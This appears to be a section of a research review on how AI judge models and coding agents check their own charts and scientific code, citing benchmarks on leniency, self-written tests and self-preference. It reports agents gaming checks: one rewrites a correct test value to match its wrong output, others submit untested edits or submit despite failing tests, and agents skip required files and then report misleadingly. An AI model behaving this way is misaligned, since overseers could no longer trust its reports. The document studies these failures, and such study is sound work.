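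A judge model that scores too generously ends such a loop early, so it matters how closely judge models agree with people and whether they tend to score too high or too low.

### How judge models compare with people

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, collected 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. Three crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and three experts reviewed the ratings. Xie and colleagues then had 12 models rate 648 of the images. This table gives the results for six commercial models, along with VisJudge, an open model that they trained on the human ratings:

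| Rater | Average score | Average error | Correlation with people | Correlation on data fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.13 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.02 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 3.36 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 3.53 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.56 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.64 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.87 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
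| VisJudge | 3.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Five of the six commercial models scored charts higher than people did, by 0.23 to 0.74 points. None of the models had made the charts they judged, so the higher scores reflect leniency toward charts in general. For example, people gave one chaotic treemap (a chart of nested rectangles) 1.67, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 3.08 and praised its spatial organisation.

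A model can match the average human score and still be a poor judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was within about 0.1 points of the human average because its overly high and overly low scores nearly cancelled out, but its scores had the lowest correlation with human scores of the six judges. Some of the disagreement may come from weighting criteria differently. Gemini gave 2.94 to a dashboard that people rated 4.17, mainly because of one inconsistency in the data, which could be a good reason for an agent to give its own analysis a low score.

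The data-fidelity column measures only visible distortions, such as a bar chart whose axis doesn't start at zero, because charts from the web usually come without their data and neither the people nor the models could check the plotted values. Even for these distortions, the commercial models' correlations were between 0.18 and 0.39, and on dashboards GPT-5's was about zero.

To test whether better judging leads to better plots, Xie and colleagues used three judges to give feedback inside MatPlotAgent, with seven different models writing the plotting code. Feedback from the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the quality score for six of the seven, by 2.4 points out of 100 on average across all seven. Feedback from the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B lowered it for four. An agent with a poor judge can therefore do worse than one that submits its first plot. VisJudge, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained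 on human ratings, raised the score for all seven models, by 6.1 points on average.

Newer models seem to be better judges, at least when they have something to compare the plot with. *From Pixel to Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on writing code that reproduces a given figure. Three judge models saw the original and the copy side by side and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. The judges' overall scores correlated with human scores at 0.79 for GPT-5.1, 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges agreed with humans more closely on whether the chart type matched (0.86–0.90) than on whether the data matched (0.75–0.81).

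The three judges differed a good deal in leniency, with GPT-5.1 giving the highest scores throughout. For the Python figures made by Gemini 3 Flash, the average score was 85 from GPT-5.1, 77 from GPT-5.6 Luna and 68 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. These differences matter more for a harness with a fixed pass mark than for ranking models. With a pass mark of 80, an average figure from this set would pass under GPT-5.1 and fail under the other two.

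*VisEditBench* (Rahman, Azimlu and colleagues, 2026) found similarly good agreement between human and automatic scores on 1,395 tasks in which a model must repair or restyle an existing chart. The judge is given the instruction, the input or reference chart, and the new chart. GPT-4o is the usual judge, but Gemini 2.5 Pro grades GPT-4o's charts to avoid the bias of a model grading its own work. Five people rescored several thousand of the results with the same rubric, and their scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the automatic ones.

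Most of the rescored charts came from GPT-4o, so under this rule the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's scores in VisJudge-Bench. One likely reason for the difference is that a specific question like "Did the edit move the legend off the data?" is easier to answer consistently than "How good is this dashboard?" Another is that code scores zero on every measure if it fails to run, which widens the range of scores and tends to raise a correlation. Neither study tested these explanations.

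An experiment in *ICHART2CODE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for interactive charts, supports the first one. Given the same evidence, the judge either gave an overall score for each quality or answered a list of yes-or-no questions that people had written for that chart. Using the questions raised its correlation with human scores from 0.74–0.82 to 0.92–0.96 and cut its average error from 15–20 points to 4–9. Part of this improvement came from the experiment's design, because the human scores were the share of the same questions that people answered with yes. The result still favours a specific rubric over a general impression. However, the people who wrote these questions had a correct version of the chart in front of them, whereas cmbagent's rubric comes from a model that has to rely on its own knowledge.

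The same limitation applies to *AstroVisBench* (2025), in which a vision-language model grades astronomy plots. The paper reports that a subset of the grades correlated well with experts' grades, but that the model may still disagree with experts elsewhere. The cmbagent paper points out that the benchmark supplies a correct final figure, which an agent in the middle of a new analysis doesn't have.

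Looking at a rendered chart can help an agent improve it. Rahman and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o that writes several versions of a chart edit, renders them, chooses one by its appearance and refines it. The agent's pass rate was 68%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o in one attempt. Without the refinement step, the agent's rate was 60%. The largest gain, from 10% to 63%, was in matching a chart to a given style, a task where the agent has a target image to work toward.

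### What the picture leaves out

Suppose a hospital asks for a chart of average length of stay by month. The script drops every row without a discharge date, which removes the patients who are still in hospital. This excludes the longest recent stays, so the line slopes gently downward. A judge model is shown a smooth line, labelled axes and a believable trend. The chart would look the same if patients really were going home sooner, so the judge can't detect the error from the image alone.

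A judge that receives only an image and a rubric can't see how the plot was made, so it has to treat identical images alike. It can therefore miss dropped rows, a wrong filter or invented data. For example, if a script fails to load a file and substitutes random numbers around a sensible average, the plot may look normal. Being better at reading images would not help the judge, because the missing information isn't in the image. It would need the source table, the code, or at least the number of rows that should have been plotted.

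Some data errors are visible in the plot. Anyone who looks can see a percentage above 100, an empty panel or a missing month, and a judge that knew the expected shape could see the error in the doubly scaled spectrum. The errors that go unnoticed are those that leave the plot plausible, like the silent failures described earlier.

This argument is based on what the judge receives. Testing it would mean planting errors in the data, such as dropped rows, and comparing a judge that sees only the image with one that also sees the table, which none of the benchmarks above did. *ICHART2CODE* comes closest, since its judge had the data files as well as the rendered chart. People agreed with 94% of that judge's passes on items about appearance, but only 77% of its passes on items about the data. So giving a judge the data doesn't guarantee that it will compare the chart with the data carefully.

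The benchmark also includes errors that appear only when someone uses the chart. One generated heatmap looked very similar to the original but showed the wrong content when the user hovered over a cell. An agent that checked charts by operating them in a browser raised the data-fidelity score by an average of 5 percentage points compared with a single attempt. One round of ordinary self-critique lowered that score by 8 to 10 points for two of the four models tested.

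Judge models also miss errors that are visible in the image. In *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to plant errors in 600 good scientific images from fields such as biology, chemistry and physics. Each edit altered a detail, removed an element, added a false one or swapped two labels. After experts checked the results, 1,600 test images remained. Li and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably find and describe such errors, or repair them without damaging the rest of the image. A model that misses a swapped label is unlikely to catch a subtly wrong curve.

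Captions can mislead a judge as well. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested models on 250 scientific figures, in some cases with part of the figure blurred or with a biased caption. Models that were good at reading figures were not always good at reporting that evidence was missing or at disregarding the biased captions. In a plot loop, the agent that made the mistake usually writes the title and legend too. If the hospital chart's title says "all patients", a judge may take this as a fact about the data. The study did not test judges inside such a loop, but its results are a reason to withhold the agent's description of a plot until the judge has described the plot itself.

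### Whether agents look at their figures

All of this assumes that a model looks at the plot. The cmbagent harness ensures this by sending every new figure to the judge. A general-purpose coding agent usually has to open the image file itself, and it may not.

Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers, with a fresh session for each. The agent wrote its own code and produced figures comparing its results with the paper's. Huang inspected 61 sessions to see whether the agent had used its figures to check its work, and found none in which it opened a figure it had just made, noticed a problem and redrew it.

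That count covers the whole sequence, so some agents may have opened a figure and found nothing to fix. But figures can go wrong in many small ways, and it would be surprising if 61 sessions produced none worth redrawing. The agents did check their numbers, which came within 5% of the published value for 76% of 571 claims. They could check these against the paper's text, without looking at an image.

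The model can inspect its own output when the workflow includes that step. In a second experiment, Huang had a fresh session write a six-page comment on one of the papers. The agent compiled the document, read the PDF back and revised it without human help.

Agents also skip files they are required to read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), they left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of their reports on those runs were misleading. An agent's statement that its figure looks right therefore needs support from the transcript, which records whether the agent opened the image.

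## How an agent's own tests can pass wrong scientific code

A test runs a program on a chosen input, compares the output with an expected value, and passes if the two are close enough. When an agent tests its own program, it chooses the input, works out the expected value and decides what counts as close enough. A mistake in any of these can let a wrong program pass.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied such tests in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how objects such as beams and plates bend, stretch or vibrate. A program divides the object into small pieces called elements, sets up approximate equations for each one, and solves them all together.

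The researchers extended an earlier benchmark, FEM-Bench, to 17 harder tasks. Each task names a Python function and describes the physics, the numerical method and the required output in detail. Some functions are short, such as one that updates the stress in a metal bar stretched past its elastic limit. Others are complete solvers for a bending plate or a vibrating solid. Fifteen models attempted each task five times, so each model wrote 85 programs. A program succeeded only if its output matched a reference program's output on every test input, none of which the models ever saw.

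### Writing code and writing tests

In a separate part of the study, the same models wrote tests for these functions. A test counted as successful only if it passed the reference program and failed every faulty program the researchers assigned to it. In both parts, each model gave a single response and could not run any code.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.1% | 49.9% |
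| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 54.1% | 74.3% |

The 15 models clearly rank differently on programs than on tests. Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only half of its tests succeeded. Astra ranked first on tests, and Luna ranked third even though its programs were wrong almost half the time. Programs and tests are scored by different rules, so the difference between a model's two scores means little.

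To write a program, a model has to carry out a procedure the task describes. To write a test for it, the model has to find an input on which a wrong program gives a noticeably different answer, and know the right answer without relying on the program. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, even on the same task. With all the helper functions supplied, Fable 5.1 wrote a correct plate-bending program five times out of five, but none of its tests for that task succeeded.

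The reverse happened with the shape functions of the Specht element, which are formulas for how a triangular piece of plate bends between its corners. Only 4 of 75 programs across all the models were correct, but every test that Fable 5.1, Astra and five other models wrote for this task succeeded, probably because correct shape functions obey simple rules that a test can check without the full formula, such as equalling 1 at one corner and 0 at the others.

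The test scores may overstate how well the models can test code. The prompt named and described the behaviour to test, whereas an agent working alone has to decide what to test. The researchers also chose the faulty programs, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

### When the agent can run its code

Six of the models also worked as agents, each in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which the researchers built for the study, lets the model run Python code and submit a program. It accepts a submission only if the model has run some code and the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands, an open-source harness, adds tools such as file editing and web browsing.

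Hamdi and colleagues estimated two chances for each setup: that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and that all three do. If *c* of the five attempts at a task succeeded, the second estimate is the number of ways to pick three successes divided by the number of ways to pick any three attempts:

*P*(all three succeed) = C(*c*, 3) / C(5, 3)

If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, the chance that three attempts drawn at random from those five all succeed is 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 100%, because only two of the five failed. The higher figure matters to someone who can check three programs and keep the right one. A scientist who has no answer key and has to trust whatever the agent submits should use the lower one.

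Models usually did better when they could run code. For Claude Opus 5, the chance that all three attempts succeed rose from 65.9% with a single response to 77.1% in SimpleAgent and 78.8% in OpenHands, the best result for any single agent. DeepSeek V4 Flash's share of correct programs doubled in SimpleAgent, from 32.9% to 65.9%. Luna's chance of three successes barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.2%.

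The six models submitted 926 programs in total as agents, and 249 (27%) were wrong. The agents had tested all 249 in some way before submitting them. Another 94 runs ended without a submission, nearly all because they reached a limit on tokens or time.

### Six weaknesses in the tests

To find out why the tests had missed the errors, the researchers read more than 20 of the failed runs and listed weaknesses. Three judge models then independently labelled all 249 runs, each of which could receive several labels. The judges agreed completely on 104 runs. Astra decided the other 145 after reading the evidence and the judges' reasons.

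The last column of this table gives Fleiss' κ, which measures how well the three judges agreed at first. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Weakness | Failed runs | Share of the 249 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases | 182 | 73.1% | 0.61 |
| Checks are too general | 175 | 70.3% | 0.67 |
| Test and program share an error | 71 | 28.5% | 0.73 |
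| Agent changes the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| Agent changes the program after testing | 15 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
| Tolerance is too loose | 11 | 4.4% | 0.55 |

These are shares of failed runs, so they don't show that 73.1% of all agent runs have thin tests. Nobody labelled the successful runs, and their tests may have been just as thin. The judges also saw the reference program and the benchmark results, so they knew each program was wrong before they looked for a weakness in its tests, and that hindsight makes it easy to say the tests should have covered the case that failed.

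GPT-5.6 Sol's tests of a solver for vibrating solids covered too few cases. They used only a cube with sides of length 1, lined up with the coordinate axes. The tests passed, but the solver failed on a mesh of distorted elements.

A test that uses a cube like this can pass despite a serious bug. To compute the strain in an element, a solver uses the Jacobian, a matrix that relates a standard cube to the element's real shape. Suppose a program swaps the rows and columns of this matrix by mistake. When the element is a cube lined up with the axes, every entry off the diagonal is zero, so the swap changes nothing. The program gives the right answer for such cubes of any size, but a wrong one for most skewed elements.

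GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, failed on distorted elements in the same task after relying on general checks. It confirmed that the solver's stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the solver responded properly when the whole body moved without deforming, and that the Jacobian had the right determinant for a unit cube. A correct solver does have these properties, but so do many wrong ones. The stiffness matrix of an element is

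*K* = ∫ *B*ᵀ*DB* d*V*

where *B* turns displacements into strains and *D* turns strains into stresses. If *D* is symmetric, *K* is symmetric for any *B*, right or wrong, so this check cannot find a mistake in *B*. It can still catch other errors, such as an entry in the wrong place when the program combines the elements. General checks and thin coverage often went together, with 137 of the 249 runs receiving both labels.

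More tests don't help if they share an error with the program. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, misread a material parameter in the task about a stretched metal bar and used the same misreading to calculate the expected stresses for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five benchmark checks.

Suppose a metal bar has a stiffness *E* of 200 GPa and a hardening modulus *H* of 50 GPa. Once the bar starts to deform permanently, the stress should rise by *EH*/(*E* + *H*) = 40 GPa per unit of strain. An agent that mistakes *H* for this slope will use 50 GPa in both the program and its test. For an extra strain of 0.001, the stress should rise by 40 MPa, but both will give 50 MPa, so the test passes. It would pass at any other strain too. To expose the mistake, the expected value has to come from a source other than the agent's formula, such as a published example or a measurement.

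In a similar task, Kimi K3's test had the correct expected stress, so the program's wrong output failed it. The agent then left the program unchanged and replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output. The program passed the revised test but failed three of the five benchmark checks.

Luna had working tests for the same task, and its program passed them. Luna then changed how the program updated the plastic strain (the permanent part of the deformation) and submitted the new version without testing it. That version produced a negative total for a quantity that can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 cases of this kind occurred in SimpleAgent, which requires a clean final run but doesn't check that the submitted program is the one that ran. A harness could prevent this by submitting the file that was tested.

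The rarest weakness is also the simplest. In one of its tests, Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing for. To see what this does, take a steel bar 1 metre long with a cross-section of 1 cm², and pull it with a force of 40 newtons. It should stretch by

*u* = *FL* / *EA* = (40 × 1) / (2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁴) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ m

or 2 micrometres. Suppose that the test accepts any answer within 10 micrometres of this. A program that always returns zero is off by 2 micrometres, so it passes. A program that returns −2 micrometres, as if the bar got shorter, is off by 4 and passes as well. So does one that returns 11 micrometres, more than five times the right answer.

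A relative tolerance avoids this. If the test allows an error of 0.1% of the expected value, the answer has to be within 0.002 micrometres, and all three programs fail. When the right answer is zero, as it is at the fixed end of the bar, a relative tolerance would require an exact match, so the test also needs a small absolute tolerance chosen to suit the problem. A default tolerance can be too large. The allclose function in NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, has a default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. In a model of a very small device whose parts move by 10⁻⁹ metres, allclose would accept an answer of zero.

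### When the test is wrong

An agent may be right to change a failing test, because the mistake can be in the test. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often tests written by models are wrong. They had four models from 2024 write ten tests for each of several hundred short programming problems, then compared the expected outputs with those of a correct solution. Between 77% and 90% of the expected outputs were right, depending on the model and the problem set, but all ten were right for only 44% to 59% of the problems.

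These errors made debugging harmful in many cases. On a strict version of HumanEval, a set of basic programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.0% at the first attempt. After two rounds of repairs based on details of its own failed tests, it solved 79.3%. When the repairs were based on the benchmark's tests instead, it solved 94.5%. The model used correct feedback well, but its own tests led it to break programs that had worked.

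On the basic problems, a failed test was more likely to come from a correct program than from a wrong one. Suppose a model's tests fail 80% of wrong programs and 20% of correct ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, the tests raise 18 false alarms and catch 8 wrong programs. On harder problems, where only 40 of 100 are correct, the same tests raise 8 false alarms and catch 48 wrong programs. This may be why GPT-4o did benefit from its own tests on a set of competition problems, where its success rate rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it learned only whether its program had failed. As models write more correct programs on the first attempt, a larger share of their failed tests will be false alarms unless the tests also improve.

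The same researchers also tried leaving out the expected outputs. They gave the model only a record of how the variables changed as the program ran, and it had to judge whether anything looked wrong. GPT-4o's success rate on a second set of basic problems rose from 76.5% to 79.1%, but results for the other models were mixed.

Newer models still write many wrong tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four 2026 models write tests for changes to real Python projects, using only a description of each change. The developers' own code, which was correct, passed between 30% (GPT-5.6) and 56% (Claude Fable 5) of each model's test sets. Some of the tests it failed may have been reasonable readings of a vague description, but an agent that trusted them would have started changing code that worked.

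Telling agents to write more tests seems to have little effect on how many tasks they solve. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so four of the six were also run with instructions changed to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which could be chance, while the amount of computation changed considerably for three of the models.

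That result is about extra tests, since the projects already had tests that the agents could run. The agents' test files also contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so the agent has to notice the error itself.

### A separate tester

If an agent's tests tend to repeat its misreadings, another model might write better ones. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Fable 5.1 and Astra, with one writing the program and the other testing it. The tester received the task description and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote its own tests and kept them across versions of the program. After each round, it sent the coder written comments and the names of the failed tests. Only the tester could approve the final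 submission.

| Setup | Chance that all three attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| Astra alone, one response | 68.8% |
| Fable 5.1 alone, one response | 79.4% |
| Fable 5.1 writes, Astra tests | 84.7% |
| Astra writes, Fable 5.1 tests | 88.8% |

In one run, Fable 5.1 wrote a solver for a rubber-like material. Its first version matched a known exact solution for a uniform stretch to within about 10⁻¹¹, but it failed 7 of the 15 tests that Astra ran with other loads and meshes. Fable 5.1 corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, so every point inside should have moved with it, but one didn't. Fable 5.1 traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark's checks. Shifting the boundary is the kind of general check that GLM-5.2 had relied on too much,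 but here it found a real error.

The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a separate tester. Neither model worked as a single agent in the study, so the only comparison is with single responses written without running any code. Claude Opus 5 gained 11 to 13 points on this measure when it moved from a single response to one of the two harnesses. The best pair beat Fable 5.1 by 9 points, so the ability to run code could explain the whole difference. The pairs also used more computation than a single response. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that agents can become more accurate and consistent when a second model chooses each action, but that this takes much more computation. A fair test would give a single agent the same amount of computation as the pair.

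The two pairs made 170 submissions, all with the tester's approval, and 16 were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 involved the Specht shape functions, either as the task itself or in the version of the plate task where the coder has to write them. When the plate task supplied the shape functions, both pairs succeeded every time.

As testers, Fable 5.1 and Astra approved a wrong program for the shape functions in eight out of ten runs, even though all the tests they had written for the same functions earlier in the study were successful. In that earlier part, they had been told which behaviour to test and only had to catch faults that the researchers had chosen. A high score on a test-writing benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a model will catch another model's real mistakes.

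### What an unnoticed mistake costs

A FEM-Bench run ends with the submission, but people usually build on a program after it is written. A fitting routine, for example, becomes part of an analysis that supplies the numbers for a plot. Cuadron and Gupta measured what happens when nobody notices a mistake in the earlier code. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests based on the developers' own tests grade every step, but the agent never learns the result. Only 15 of the projects are scientific or numerical, so this is mainly evidence about ordinary software.

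On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains of 20 requests. Much of this drop is expected, because each chain has 20 chances to fail. If each request succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent would complete all 20 without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents did so in 39% of chains. The 51% figure is higher because it also counts chains in which the agent made a mistake and later repaired it.

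A controlled comparison gives better evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Three models attempted the same requests, starting both from the developers' correct code and from code with a mistake the model had made earlier and not noticed. The table shows how often they failed the new request, not counting the old mistake.

| Model | Starting from correct code | Starting from code with an unnoticed mistake |
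|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be chance, but the other two are too large for that.

Agents also broke features they had built themselves. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three commands, each of which worked by itself, to a library for command-line programs. The next request was to make the three work together. In a new conversation, the agent redesigned them, reasoning that they were only one commit old and so had no earlier behaviour to preserve. All 41 tests it could see for that part of the library passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed because two of the commands no longer worked alone.

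The agents' own tests gave little warning of such mistakes. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing test run were still wrong. The error rate for all submissions was 8.6%, and the published figures imply a rate of about 9% for those without a passing run.

Cuadron and Gupta also compared 300 wrong submissions with 300 correct ones, which the FEM-Bench study did not do. The agent's last test run before submitting passed for 78% of the wrong submissions and 73% of the correct ones, so a passing run was no sign that the work was right. In at least 43 of the wrong submissions, the agent submitted its work even though the last mention of a test in its own output reported a failure, and the submission later failed that same test in grading.

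Having another agent review the finished code did not solve the problem. Ten models each judged 2,180 programs, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests before deciding. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. OpenAI's models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. OpenAI's models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs, even though they weren't told which model wrote each one.

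The reviewers' tests were no better than their verdicts. Each wrong program had a correct counterpart, so a useful set of tests would fail the wrong program and pass the correct one. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but its tests did this for only 12.8% of the program pairs. The tester in FEM-Bench had the advantage of a very detailed description and could test one version after another. That may be why the FEM-Bench pairs did so much better, but nobody has compared the two setups on the same tasks.

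A very small amount of outside information did help in another experiment. After each failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. When a repair succeeded, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on correct code. But some repairs broke working features, and the share of chains in which an agent did this rose by 3 to 9 points.

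Some of the hidden tests that triggered these messages were faulty. A judge model re-ran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests in the main experiment to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it, so the agents' true completion rate is probably somewhat higher than 51%. In everyday use, no hidden tests trigger these messages, so someone has to run the program and notice that the result is wrong before asking for the next step.

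## Why models overrate their own work

An inflated self-score has four likely causes. The grader may rely on the same wrong assumption that caused the error. It may give higher scores to text it recognises as its own, or stick to an answer it has already given in the same conversation. Training may also have rewarded the model for getting a grader's approval or for producing code that runs.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

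Kaddour and colleagues compared predicted with actual success on 100 coding tasks. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some gave estimates before the work began, seeing only the task and the existing code. Others saw the work partway through or reviewed the finished patch. The researchers told an "adversarial" reviewer to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

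| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, adversarial review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **True success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

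The estimates fell during the work by similar amounts whether or not the patch eventually worked, so the drop was weak evidence of growing realism and gave little help in deciding which runs to stop.

Reviewers of finished patches were hardly better than chance at telling working patches from failing ones. Given one of each, an ordinary reviewer rated the working patch as more likely to succeed 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although the differences could be due to chance. A finished patch may reassure reviewers simply because it looks plausible. On one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix needed an exact setting name that was hard to find. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

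The adversarial prompt lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points, which still left them 20 to 40 points too high. In some cases it led to a much better review. For example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that added a field to a search, but the patch failed. The adversarial reviewer found that a later function would drop the field from the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

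For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount for working patches (11 points) as for failing ones (12 points). The reviewer became harsher but no better at telling the two apart, and a statistical correction of the ordinary estimates gave better calibration. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failing patches, as a useful review should, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance. Adversarial reviews also cost about twice as much.

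Recognising their own work and defending an earlier answer cannot fully explain why models gave these high scores. The estimates were already too high before there was a patch to recognise or defend. The reviewers of finished patches had not written them in the same conversation, so they also had no earlier answer to defend.

### A shared misreading

A grader can repeat the misunderstanding of the model that did the work, just as a test written by an agent can repeat the error in the agent's program. *Confident and Wrong* shows that wrong answers can persist across repeated attempts, based on four models that each tried 50 software-repair tasks five times.

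| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs with a correct patch | Tasks with five submissions, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

The paper borrows the distinction between reliability and validity from the science of measurement. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. GPT-5 reliably submitted a patch for those 19 tasks, and the patch was always wrong. On most tasks, a model succeeded either in all five runs or in none. Getting the same chart from an agent five times therefore shows only that the agent is consistent.

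The wrong patches were alike, which suggests a consistent misreading, but the paper goes too far in calling them "nearly identical". GPT-5's wrong patches for the same task scored 0.85 for similarity of meaning but only 0.27 for overlap of text. Patches for different tasks scored 0.53 and 0.01, but any two attempts at the same bug will probably resemble each other more than that. Still, a misreading would explain why asking the model to state its interpretation before editing made so little difference, because the model would state the misreading clearly and then act on it. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

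*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested more directly whether models accept their own errors. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being shown which model wrote each answer or the conversation that produced it. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the analysis found that judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. Making the same misreading when answering and judging would produce this result, but so could a preference for familiar wording, since the judges could still see each answer's style.

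Better models may also make errors that are harder for any judge to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models contradicted themselves more often, while stronger ones tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

### A preference for its own text

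Self-preference means rating one's own output higher than it deserves. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the top rank it gives them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing how a model ranks its own medical answer with how other models rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so models favour their own answers even when the answers aren't labelled.

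Models that judge images also favor their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every vision-language model it tested, though the bias was relatively weak in GPT-4o and relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its review of earlier work, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) mentions that this may be because models score text higher when it is predictable to them. A model's own text is usually predictable to it.

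The evidence from code is more mixed. Kaddour and colleagues checked for self-preference on 25 tasks, and both judges rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches above Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Gemini's 19-point gap was close to GPT's 23-point gap, so most of GPT's apparent self-preference matched Gemini's ratings. The higher ratings also had some basis, since GPT's patches had the higher success rate on the full set of 100 tasks.

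Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, checked whether model judges favour programs written by their own model family. Six models from three companies built the same small web service from different kinds of specification. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 90 programs from 1 to 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave usable second scores for 28 of them.

| Company whose model wrote the code | Sonnet 4.6's average score | GPT-5's average score | Difference |
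|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7.55 | 8.22 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI | 6.94 | 7.94 | 1.0 |
| Google | 6.60 | 7.67 | 1.1 |

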